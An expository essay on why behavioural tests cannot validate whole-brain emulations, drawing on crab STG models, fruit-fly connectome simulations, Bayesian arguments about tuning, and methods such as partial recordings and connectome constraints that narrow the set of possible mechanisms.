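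Even the constrained models did not fully reveal the wiring. Silencing B changed A's response rate by about 3 percentage points in the recurrent circuit and not at all in the feedforward one. This difference is smaller than the models' average error, so a good prediction of the response rate would not show which circuit had produced the recordings. An early rise in A's response, which direct feedback from B would cause, was a better clue. Models seemed to need the spikes and the sparsity preference as well to reproduce this rise correctly, though Sourmpis and colleagues describe that result as subtle.

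They repeated the test with recordings from 18 mice that had learned to lick a spout after feeling a whisker move and then hearing a tone. Their models contained 1,500 neurons in six areas of the cortex. Other experiments on the same task had silenced each area at different stages, and the team checked how well the models predicted the change in licking. The standard models were wrong by an average of 21 percentage points and the constrained models by 16. The difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the simulation, and the constrained models underestimated the importance of three of the six areas. The test was also not entirely blind, because the team chose the strength of the simulated light that best matched the mice's licking.

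The simulated test also did not show whether a model needs spiking neurons. Models with and without spikes predicted the effects of light about equally well, and the small difference was not statistically significant. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest this is because the light affected many neurons at once for a relatively long time, and that spikes might matter more if a disturbance were precisely timed or acted on a small group of cells.

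## The argument against validating an emulation by behaviour alone

Models that matched a circuit's undisturbed activity almost perfectly could still badly mispredict how it would respond when light switched some of its neurons on or off. Validating a brain emulation by its behaviour poses the same problem on a larger scale. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Many different mechanisms can produce a given behaviour within a stated tolerance.
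2. Any set of tests covers only finitely many situations.
3. Mechanisms that agree on every test can differ in other situations.
4. An emulation has to be right about the brain's internal dynamics, or at least about what the brain would do in situations that nobody has tested.

Therefore, passing behavioural tests does not establish that an emulation is right.

"Behaviour" here means what an animal or person does, such as moving or speaking. The output in the STG experiments was the timing of the motor neurons' spikes, which gives an observer more information than most behavioural tests would. The conclusion is only that passing a behavioural test does not prove an emulation valid, so passing could still be strong evidence.

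The two halves of premise 4 need different support. If an emulation must have the right internal dynamics, premise 1 is nearly enough by itself, because two mechanisms could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ inside. If it only has to behave correctly in new situations, the argument also needs premises 2 and 3.

### How much a person's behaviour could reveal

The crab evidence for premise 1 comes from a simple behaviour. Prinz and colleagues checked 15 features of the rhythm in a model with 31 conductances. Even if each feature gave an exact equation, 15 equations in 31 unknowns would normally leave the conductances free to vary in 16 directions. A person, by contrast, can recall a childhood, solve puzzles and play the piano. Each of these abilities adds constraints, and perhaps only one mechanism could satisfy them all.

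Information theory limits how far this objection can go. One bit of output can at best halve the number of candidates, so $N$ bits can distinguish at most $2^N$ mechanisms. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, carries about 10 bits per second. With 16 waking hours a day, 80 years of behaviour would provide

$$10 \times 3600 \times 16 \times 365 \times 80 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits}$$

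A human brain has roughly $10^{14}$ synapses. If each were independently either weak or strong, specifying them all would take $10^{14}$ bits, about 6,000 times as many as a lifetime of behaviour provides. A 40-hour programme of tests would provide about 1.4 million bits.

This comparison shows that rich behaviour doesn't necessarily contain enough information to identify the mechanism that produces it, but it doesn't prove premise 1 for people. Synapses don't vary independently, because genes and development restrict them, and some differences between synapses may never affect behaviour. A camera could also record details, such as a tremor, that the estimate of 10 bits leaves out. More tests help only if their results depend on something the earlier tests didn't measure. In the cell with three constant conductances, a thousand different injected currents would still reveal only two numbers,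 and a thousand vocabulary questions might reveal little about how a person handles fear.

### Finite tests and Block's machine

Premise 2 is hard to deny, but one could reply that testing a sample of situations is enough. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 situations at random from those the emulation will face, and the emulation passes in all of them. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent.

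That confidence extends only to situations like those in the sample, and an emulated person would soon face unfamiliar ones. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, expect that leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality, needs and goals. They suggest giving the first tests immediately after the transfer so that these changes do not confuse the comparison, but those tests would leave the emulation's later life untested. A low failure rate can also hide rare but serious failures, such as acting differently from the original person in an emergency.

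Ned Block described an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A typed conversation of up to an hour has a finite number of possible transcripts. Suppose programmers list every transcript in which one party's replies are all sensible, and store the list in a machine. At each turn, the machine finds a transcript that begins with the whole conversation so far and gives the next reply in it. The machine would pass any test of up to an hour, but Block argued that it would not be intelligent, because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. In a 1995 essay, he had the programmers copy how one person, his Aunt Bubbles, would reply. The machine would then pass as an emulation of her while only looking up sentences.

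Block's lookup table would be too large to build. Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English text carries about one bit of information, so there are roughly $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, sensible texts of 1,000 characters. The observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that was possible in principle. But someone testing a real emulation can rule out a lookup table of this size.

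The size of the table also partly supports the objection to premise 1. Any physical system that can converse sensibly for an hour must work out its replies from something far more compact than a list of conversations, so behaviour does rule out some mechanisms. But it does not rule out every wrong mechanism that is compact, such as a language model trained on someone's diary.

### Any working crab, or this crab

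The experiments on temperature and acidity suggest a reply to premise 3. Crabs with different conductances respond similarly over most of the conditions they meet, and their stomachs all work. If so many different sets of conductances work well enough in crabs, perhaps it does not matter which one a model has.

This is reasonable if the aim is a model of crabs in general and the model's solution is one that a crab could have. But a solution found by fitting a model to one task may not work on another. In 2026, after the release of a new fruit fly connectome, hobbyists connected simulations of it to video games, and one virtual fly appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the demonstration's maker said it was overtrained on one track and did not generalise to others. It also made little use of what the fly could see.

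The reply fails if the aim is to emulate a particular individual. Crabs with similar rhythms at 11 °C lose them at different temperatures, so a model of some other working crab could not predict the temperature at which this one would lose its rhythm. *Say What Was Not Said*, a commentary on brain simulation, makes the same point about whole brains, where a structural change may have dramatic effects in one brain and inconsequential effects in another. A surgeon who wanted to rehearse an operation on an emulation would need one that reproduces the patient's own mechanism rather than any healthy person's.

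The commentary also describes neuroscientist Yves Frégnac's concern that differences in synaptic strength among cells of the same type may store information and should not be treated as noise. If so, a model whose synaptic strengths had the right average and spread could behave like a normal person but have none of the original person's memories.

Two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour now may also behave differently later. An emulation that copied a crab's conductances but not the process that regulates them might match the animal's behaviour perfectly until an injury, and then fail to recover as the animal would.

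In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, Sebastian Seung complains that one of the best-known simulation projects lacks a well-defined criterion for success. He proposes a "specific Turing test", in which a simulation has to pass for a particular individual, but he thinks it will be useful only when simulations come close to the real thing. He jokes that no "Mouse-tin Guerre" will fool anyone soon, a reference to the French peasant Martin Guerre. In the 1550s, an impostor passed this kind of test with a brain different from Guerre's, living with Guerre's wife for about three years and convincing many people who had known her husband.

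### What an emulation has to get right

Some researchers define success by what an emulation does, which seems to conflict with premise 4. Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the model's behaviour matches the original person's. Their reason is practical. A modeller has to choose how many compartments each neuron has, how precisely to store each number and how often to update the simulation, and nobody knows in advance which improvements are worth the extra computation. Tests can help to decide. For example, if the time step is too long, simulated neurons fire in an artificial synchrony that gradually disappears as the modeller shortens the step.

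Their neural tests compare firing rates, the intervals between spikes and the correlations between neurons. Their behavioural tests include standard measures of memory, planning and language, along with questions about personal memories. The aim is to match the original person rather than to score highly, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

This position is closer to premise 4 than it first appears, because Linssen and Koene also want an emulation to represent the brain's mechanisms. They call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for assessing fidelity.

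*A theory of neural emulators* (Mitelut, 2024) goes further and proposes that, with enough data recorded in enough detail, an artificial neural network could reproduce an animal's behaviour and even its conscious states, although nobody had explained how the brain produces them. Such a network, which Mitelut calls a "neural emulator", learns to predict the animal's neural activity and behaviour from recordings of both.

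His main argument is that the same neural state can have different causes. Electrical stimulation during awake brain surgery can produce emotions, images and a desire to act. He also imagines replacing the natural inputs to two neurons with artificial ones that make the neurons fire exactly as before. He argues that the person could not detect the change from the inside, even if someone did this to the whole brain. Conscious states would therefore depend on the neural activity and not on what caused it.

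Even if this is right about a state that has already occurred, it does not tell us what the system will do next. A device that replayed yesterday's inputs to the two neurons would keep replaying them even if the room caught fire. To respond properly, it would have to supply the inputs the neurons would naturally receive in a fire, and premise 3 gives a reason to doubt that these can be worked out from recordings made in other situations.

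Mitelut answers that a network trained on neural activity as well as behaviour will implicitly capture the causes. The standard models that Sourmpis and colleagues fitted to neural activity are evidence against assuming this, because they mispredicted the effects of light. Mitelut also appeals to the universal approximation theorem to suggest that the network's design does not matter. But that theorem shows only that some network can approximate a given function, not that training on limited data will find the right function.

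Mitelut calculates that 15 rodents, recorded at 128 places in the brain 1,000 times a second for two years, would provide on the order of 100 trillion data points, about as many as he estimates were used to train GPT-4, a large language model. That count overstates how much the network could learn, because samples a millisecond apart are often nearly the same. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so 128 signals would miss or average over almost all of them. Mitelut says that whether such emulators are feasible is an empirical question.

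He is more convincing about tolerance. Neural activity is noisy and may be chaotic, so even a perfect copy would soon diverge from the original, and someone has to decide how much divergence is acceptable. Premise 4 therefore can't require exact agreement. The premise may also be false for some purposes. If a company wants only to predict how shoppers choose between familiar products, it can test a model on such choices and ignore the mechanism. But by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, that model would be a simulation, not an emulation.

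### What tuning does to the evidence

A defender of behavioural tests could accept all four premises but object that they ignore whether the model was fitted to the behaviour it reproduces. Suppose researchers build a model from a map of a brain's wiring and measurements of its cells' properties, without ever fitting it to behaviour. They then connect it to a virtual body, and it finds food and eats. It would be a remarkable coincidence if a seriously wrong model did this.

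Bayes' theorem shows how strong this evidence could be. Let $R$ mean that the model has the right mechanism and $W$ that it has a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{pass})}{P(W \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid R)}{P(\text{pass} \mid W)}$$

Suppose that before the test we give the model a 10 per cent chance of being right, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that a right model passes 80 per cent of the time, failing otherwise because of measurement errors, and that a wrong model passes 2 per cent of the time, close to the share of Prinz and colleagues' circuits that passed their stricter test. A right model is then 40 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, so a pass raises the odds to 40 to 9, a probability of 82 per cent.

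Now suppose the researchers could not measure every parameter, so they try different values for the missing ones until the model passes. If the tries are independent, a wrong model passes within $n$ tries with probability $1 - 0.98^n$.

| Settings tried | Chance that a wrong model passes | Chance that a right model passes | Probability of being right after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% | 82% |
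| 10 | 18% | almost 100% | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | almost 100% | 11% |

After 100 tries, a pass barely changes the original 10 per cent. Training a neural network usually weakens the evidence further, because each adjustment moves the model towards the desired behaviour and is much more effective than a random try.

Tuning a model weakens the evidence from a behavioural test only if it helps the model pass that test. If researchers tune a model on feeding and then test it on grooming, the grooming result can still be strong evidence, as long as the changes that improved feeding did not also make grooming more likely. Setting a parameter from a separate measurement of the cells does not weaken the evidence in this way.

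The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody knows how often a wrong brain model would pass a given test. The rate depends on which wrong models we consider. A model with random wiring might almost never find food, whereas one with the right wiring and the wrong ion channels might find it as often as a correct model would. A pass would then be strong evidence against random wiring but no evidence against the wrong channels. So degeneracy limits what a behavioural test can show, even when nobody has tuned the model.

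### How much anyone can measure

This defence of behavioural tests depends on having enough measurements to make tuning unnecessary. Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, argue that a lack of such constraints is one reason why no simulation of a complete mammalian brain had come close to explaining even the complexity of animal behaviour. Their examples are the STG and the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, both of which researchers have studied very thoroughly but still do not fully understand, mainly because their parameters vary and change over time. If measurements leave so much undetermined in the STG's roughly 30 neurons or the worm's 302, anyone simulating a mammalian brain will have to guess or tune far more.

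Stiefel and Brooks give three other reasons. Nervous systems are organised at several levels, from molecules upwards, and each level needs its own methods. Animals' brains are also specialised for their habitats. Finally, simulation projects usually lack a clear hypothesis. This matters for the calculation above because a simulation cannot fail if nobody has said what it should do, so passing is no evidence that it is correct.

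Their argument about parameters is weaker for outputs that may depend mostly on the wiring. One example is which neurons respond to sugar in the fruit fly model from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). According to Mineault, the researchers took the strength of each connection from the connectome and multiplied it by a single constant, which they set by trial and error. With one adjustable number for about 50 million synaptic connections, they had little room to tune the model to give the right answers. Its success in identifying neurons involved in feeding and grooming is therefore good evidence that the wiring explains much of how feeding and grooming signals travel.

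A behavioural match is weaker evidence about the parts of the model other than its wiring. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, points out that modellers have to infer from a neuron's predicted transmitter whether it excites or inhibits, and that errors here carry through to the simulated activity. Modellers also assume that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, which is probably not quite true. The review calls such a simulation "a twin of the wiring" and not of the living brain.

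### A virtual fly, part by part

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and ate. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that the behaviours were "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more cautious and describes where most of the system's parts came from.

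| Part | Origin |
|---|---|
| Wiring of about 140,000 neurons | Measured by electron microscopy |
| Whether each synapse excites or inhibits | Inferred from predicted transmitters |
| Electrical properties of the neurons | Assumed to be the same in every cell |
| Overall strength of the synapses | One constant, set by trial and error |
| Shape of the body, with 87 joints | Measured from an X-ray scan of a fly |
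| How strongly the virtual world affects sensory neurons | Chosen by hand |
| How the brain's outputs affect speed and turning | Chosen by hand |
| Leg movements during walking | A separate controller, trained to imitate real flies |

The brain model comes from Shiu and colleagues. It controls the body through a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them. In the simulation, two types control turning and another controls forward speed. The trained controller converts these commands into leg movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine.

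The video therefore supports some parts of the emulation more than others. The realistic walk is no evidence for the brain model, because the controller had already learned to walk. The fly's path to the food depends on the brain model, but also on how strongly the team chose to make its signals affect turning. Grooming and feeding are better evidence, because the brain model has to carry a signal from the right sensory neurons to the right outputs. But it had already done this in 2024 without a body, so the video adds little. The fly's visual system adds even less, since Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" and says it hardly influences the behaviour.

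Eon Systems also says that the results do not prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. The simulation mostly lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so a simulated fly would respond to sugar in the same way whether it had just eaten or was starving.

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a realistic walk can be weak evidence that an emulation is accurate. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body. The worm has no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has neurons in total. The researchers sent signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained an artificial neural network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs,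 rewarding it for imitating real flies.

The model walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues had built the worm's part from its connectome and never trained that part, so one could truthfully have called the model a real connectome controlling a body. In terms of the Bayesian calculation, they had deliberately built a wrong model and it passed. A single success can't show how often wrong models would pass, but it makes 2 per cent look far too low for a walking test with a trained interface.

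Brunton and colleagues believe that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the trained part. They did not test this, and a peer reviewer asked them to do so by replacing or shuffling the connectome. Other reviewers suggested that the model might still have some meaning, since worms and flies both move rhythmically and the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm. The paper attributes the rhythm in the worm's neurons to feedback from the stepping legs, which makes it less likely that the circuits supplied a useful rhythm but does not rule it out. One reviewer also suspected that the worm's connectome would be harder to adapt to a task such as visual navigation.

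The same reviewer asked whether Brunton and colleagues could have learned from the trained model's results that it was meaningless if they had not already known. They could not have learned this from the walk itself. The worm model does not undermine the evidence from feeding and grooming in the fly, because that evidence did not depend on a network trained to produce the behaviour.

### Failing a test and passing one

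Behavioural tests are better at refuting an emulation than at confirming one. In the Bayesian example, an untuned model's chance of being right falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent after it fails its test. Tuning makes a pass less informative but a failure more informative. If the researchers try 100 settings and none passes, the chance falls almost to zero, because a right model would almost certainly have passed at least once.

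OpenWorm is an open project to simulate *C. elegans*. Its design document *DD002* requires the simulated worm's speed and the wavelength, frequency and amplitude of its movements to fall within 15 per cent of measurements from real worms, and the project blocks any change to the model that breaks this rule. A separate test compares the correlations among the simulated neurons with those in recordings. A model that reproduces the crawling through the wrong mechanism might pass the first test but fail the second.

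Matching neural activity is a harder test than matching movement, but it can mislead in the same way. Simulations from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate rodent brain tissue in detail, produced a range of network states comparable to those in real circuits. *How Blue is the Sky?* warns against treating this resemblance as validation, because it does not show that the simulated states do anything meaningful.

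Even a clear failure does not show which part is wrong. If the virtual fly turned away from food, the fault could lie in the connectome, an incorrectly inferred synapse or the effect the team chose for a turning neuron. The brain and body also exchange signals only every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems says may be too slow for some behaviours. A modeller could correct any of these and rerun the test, but each new attempt would make an eventual pass weaker evidence that the emulation is accurate.

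## Measurements that narrow the set of possible mechanisms

A wiring diagram, a recording from some of the neurons or a fact about how synapses work can each rule out mechanisms that behavioural tests cannot. How many each rules out depends a good deal on what else the modeller knows.

### A wiring diagram and a task

Neither a wiring diagram nor a task alone determines a circuit's activity. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, combined the two in a model of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits. This part of the fly's brain is built from nearly identical columns, so they pieced together the wiring from electron-microscope reconstructions and repeated it across 721 columns. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They used studies of the cells' transmitters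 and receptors to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits.

Nobody had measured the electrical properties of all these cells. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that neurons of one type share a time constant and a resting voltage. They also assumed that a connection's strength is its number of synapses multiplied by an unknown factor, with one factor for each pair of connected types. This left 734 unknown numbers instead of more than a million. They set these numbers by training the model to estimate motion in video clips, without recordings of neural activity.

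They trained 50 models in this way. All had the same wiring and performed similarly, but their parameters differed. The team then compared the ten best models with the results of 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established for 32 cell types whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond to the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them do not.

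When the team gave the 734 parameters random values, the models still predicted brightness preferences accurately but predicted direction preferences poorly. The 32 correct brightness predictions are therefore mainly evidence that the wiring and the signs of the synapses are right, while the direction results are more informative about the trained parameters.

Training left some important questions open. In real flies, the subtype T4c responds to upward motion. The 50 models fell into three groups.

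| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The errors of the upward and downward groups differ by less than 0.4 per cent, so task performance barely distinguishes models with the correct direction for T4c from those with the opposite direction. A recording from T4c distinguishes them, and also identifies the correct brightness preferences of Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4c. Models with the correct direction for T4c had the correct preferences for both cell types, while models with the opposite direction had both reversed.

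Any claim about the contribution of wiring also depends on the network used for comparison. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, used the same fly model and initially found that the real connectome produced much lower errors early in training than a random network did. The advantage disappeared when both networks started from the same random parameters. This result concerns learning and does not contradict the predictions of neural activity.

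### Recording a few neurons

The T4c example suggests that a few recordings can add a great deal to a connectome. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of how many recordings are needed. It uses pairs of simulated networks, in which a "teacher" stands for the brain and a "student" is the model. Both have the same connections, but the modeller does not know the teacher's single-neuron parameters, such as each neuron's gain (how steeply its output rises with its input). The modeller adjusts the student until it reproduces the activity of a sample of the teacher's neurons, then checks whether the other neurons match too.

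The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome and the task together often do not determine the activity, and that recording a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of neurons required depends not on the size of the network but on the dimensionality of its activity, which is the number of independent signals needed to describe what all the neurons are doing.

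A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. Let $x_i$ be the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ its unknown gain. Suppose that the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ has strength $m_i n_j$, which the connectome reveals, and that an outside input $u$ reaches each neuron in proportion to $m_i$:

$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + m_i\Big(\sum_j n_j g_j x_j + u\Big)$$

If all the voltages start at zero, each one is always $m_i$ times a single shared signal $\kappa$, which obeys

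$$\tau\frac{d\kappa}{dt} = -\kappa + J\kappa + u, \qquad J = \sum_j n_j g_j m_j$$

If we record a neuron with $m = 2$, we know that a neuron with $m = 3$ always has 1.5 times its voltage. One recording is enough to infer the voltage of every other neuron, regardless of the network's size. Without the connectome, we would not know the values of $m$ and could not infer any other cell's voltage from the recording.

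With two independent signals, each voltage is a mixture $a_i\kappa_1 + b_i\kappa_2$, and recording two neurons is normally enough to recover both signals. But if the two neurons have $(a, b)$ equal to $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, the second recording is just twice the first. Recording neurons with $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would recover both signals. The choice of neurons therefore matters, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory estimates which ones would improve the predictions most.

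In the one-signal example, recording the voltage determines $J$ but not the gains, because many sets of gains add up to the same $J$. All of them give the same voltages until something disturbs the network. A drug that halved the gain of one neuron would change $J$ by an amount that depends on that neuron's gain, so two models that had given the same voltages could then give different ones.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested the theory on several simulated teachers. Two used real connectomes, one from a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae and one from a circuit that tracks an adult fly's heading. From recordings of a small number of neurons, they could infer the activity of the rest well above chance, but the inference failed when they withheld the connectome. Because the teachers were simulations, the student's equations had the right form, which a modeller could not count on with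 a living fly.

### When a good fit gives the wrong mechanism

Without a connectome, recordings from a few neurons can also suggest a mechanism that isn't there. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) simulated two kinds of circuit that keep a running total of their input, as a brain might when it weighs evidence over several seconds. In a line attractor, one pattern of activity excites itself just strongly enough to offset its natural decay, so it persists. In a feedforward chain, no pattern sustains itself, and the memory lasts only while the signal passes from stage to stage.

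They recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a standard model with five internal variables. Both models fitted the recorded activity excellently, but both were line attractors. Researchers sometimes diagnose a line attractor using the score $\log_2(\tau_1/\tau_2)$, where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the model's longest and second-longest time constants, and take a score above 1 as a sign of a line attractor. Both models scored above 6, which means the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest.

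A chain can hold a signal for roughly the time constant of one neuron multiplied by the number of stages. If the time constant is 10 milliseconds, a chain of 200 stages can hold a signal for about two seconds, but a chain of five can hold it for only 50 milliseconds. The small model has only five variables, so it has to use self-excitation to reproduce the longer memory.

We can calculate the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose that each neuron in a chain excites the next with a strength of 1, that every neuron also receives its own random noise, and that a researcher records only the last one. The researcher fits a single model neuron with an adjustable connection to itself. With unlimited data, Qian and colleagues' formula gives a self-connection $\hat\lambda$ and an apparent time constant $\hat\tau$ of

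$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{cov}(x_{\text{last}},\,x_{\text{previous}})}{\text{var}(x_{\text{last}})}, \qquad \hat\tau = \frac{\tau}{1-\hat\lambda}$$

| Neurons in the chain | Inferred self-connection | Apparent time constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $\tau$ |
| 2 | 0.33 | $1.5\tau$ |
| 100 | 0.91 | $11\tau$ |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | $36\tau$ |

The true self-connection is zero in every row. More data would only make the researcher more confident of the wrong value.

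Qian and colleagues found that, in nonlinear networks, the fitted models could produce steady rhythms that the original circuit did not have. This happened with four fitting methods, and mismatches remained when the researchers added units to represent the unrecorded neurons.

Partial recordings are sometimes enough to recover a circuit's true dynamics. Qian and colleagues recovered a true line attractor from 5 per cent of the neurons. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) reports similar successes with a simulated network that oscillates and another that stores a direction as a position on a ring. These circuits probably rely on feedback among their neurons, so a method biased towards feedback would introduce little error.

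The connectome is the main difference between these failures and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's success. Their student contains every neuron, connected as in the teacher, so it cannot replace a long chain with a unit that excites itself. Qian and colleagues' students had to infer the connections and, in most of the tests, had no units for the missing cells. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also failed to infer unrecorded activity without the connectome, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Both also make the favourable assumption that the student's neurons obey the same kind of equation as the teacher's.

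Qian and colleagues regard disturbing the activity directly as the obvious way to check a supposed attractor. A disturbance to the last stage of a chain fades within about one time constant, while one along a line attractor persists. They leave open how precisely an experimenter would have to target the disturbance. A good fit to undisturbed activity cannot replace this test, because Sourmpis and colleagues found that generic fitted networks predict the effects of light stimulation poorly.

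### Currents that nobody recorded

Even when a researcher knows the wiring and records every cell, it may be unclear how much of a cell's current comes from its synapses and how much from its own channels, because the voltage depends on the sum. Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents in a small neural circuit*, tested whether a model could separate the two currents. They used a dynamic clamp to make two gastric mill neurons from a crab's STG inhibit each other. A computer generated the synaptic currents, so the team knew them exactly.

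They fitted a model made partly of artificial neural networks to the two voltages and to a noisy current they injected into each cell. They held back the synaptic currents for the test. The table shows how well each version predicted the voltages and the shape of the synaptic currents. A voltage score of 1 means the spikes line up perfectly.

| Synapses in the model | Training method | Voltage score | Shape of the synaptic currents |
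|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Faster | 0.73 | One clearly wrong |
| Unconstrained | Slower | 0.80 | One clearly wrong |
| Constrained | Faster | 0.75 | One accurate, one slightly off |

All three versions got the size and timing of the currents roughly right, but in the unconstrained ones, the cell's own currents supplied part of what the synapse had supplied in the experiment. Requiring the synaptic current to follow the usual rule, with a conductance and a reversal potential, helped. The model with the best voltage score had a wrong synapse.

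This was a favourable test of the constraint, because a dynamic clamp uses exactly that rule to calculate the current of its artificial synapses, then injects that current at the electrode. Natural synapses may sit on distant branches, where the voltage differs from that at the electrode, so the rule would fit the recordings less well.

### Connections that every solution needs

All the networks in a large solution set can still share some features. In *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020) look for "certain synapses", connections that must exist in every network that produces a given set of responses.

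Their simplest example is a neuron with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with synaptic strengths $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its response is

$$y = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$$

so it stays at zero when the total input is negative. It gives a response of 1 when both inputs are 1, and no response when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$. These two observations require

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_1 - w_2 \le 0$$

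Infinitely many pairs of strengths satisfy both conditions. In all of them $w_2$ is at least 0.5, so the second synapse must exist and be excitatory. The first could be excitatory, inhibitory or absent.

Other knowledge can determine the signs of more synapses. Suppose we know from biology that $\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}$ is less than 1. Every pair that fits the responses with $w_1$ at or below zero breaks this limit, so the first synapse must be excitatory too. Noise has the opposite effect. If each response may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, then $w_2$ only has to be at least $0.5 - \varepsilon$, so the second synapse is certain to be excitatory only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

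The method predicts whether a synapse exists, and researchers can check the prediction with an electron microscope. If they do not find a synapse that the method predicted with certainty, something in the model is wrong. The method assumes that researchers have recorded all the relevant neurons in a steady state. In the example, an unrecorded third neuron active only during the first observation could have produced the whole response without either of the two synapses. Biswas and Fitzgerald therefore intend the method for small animals such as worms and larval zebrafish, in which researchers can image most of the brain.

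### Circuits with a known answer

In most brains, the true mechanism is unknown, so researchers cannot directly check a method for reconstructing it. They can first test the method on an artificial circuit. *The Brain Emulation Challenge*, from Carboncopies, a non-profit foundation that promotes brain emulation, provides data for such tests. Carboncopies grows virtual brain tissue with a simulator of neuronal development and generates the data that a microscope would produce from it. Contestants try to reconstruct the circuit and its function. The organisers, who know the answer, can score the structure, activity and behaviour separately. The tissue becomes more complicated with each level, and each level has a page listing its simplifications.

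Separate scores would expose a reconstruction that behaves correctly but has the wrong connections.

Lappalainen and colleagues used artificial circuits to test when a connectome and a task are enough to predict neural activity. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then trained copies that had the same connections but not the same strengths on the same task. When 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between neural activity in the copy and the original was 0.85. When 80 per cent existed, it fell to 0.38, probably because there were many more unknown strengths to adjust. With noisy estimates of the strengths, the median correlation was above 0.9 in both cases, so sparse wiring matters most when the strengths are unknown.

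A method that fails on a simple artificial circuit will probably fail on a brain. Passing is weaker evidence that the method will work on a brain, because the designers of the test can include only the biology they know about. If they leave out neuromodulators, the test won't penalise a method that ignores them. The test is especially easy if the method assumes the same equations that generated the data, because many wrong inferences arise when the equations differ. Burghi and colleagues' circuit is a useful compromise, since its synapses were artificial and known but its neurons were real.

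### What researchers can measure now

Most of these methods need a connectome, recordings or both. Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed what data researchers could collect as of September 2025. *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system* (Haspel, Baker and colleagues, 2023) gives further details for the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

| Animal | Wiring | Activity |
|---|---|---|
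| *C. elegans* | Complete | Every neuron can be recorded |
| Fruit fly | Several complete adult brains | Not yet every identified neuron at once |
| Larval zebrafish | Several whole brains imaged, with corrections under way | Nearly the whole brain |
| Mouse | No whole brain yet | About one million neurons in the cortex |

The zebrafish and mouse figures come from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent marker glows when calcium enters an active cell. The signal is slower than a spike. Electrodes capture individual spikes, but from only several thousand neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method had recorded single spikes from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain.

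Wiring has become much cheaper to map. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Most of these maps still omit receptors and ion channels, and researchers can track neuromodulators in only a few places at a time.

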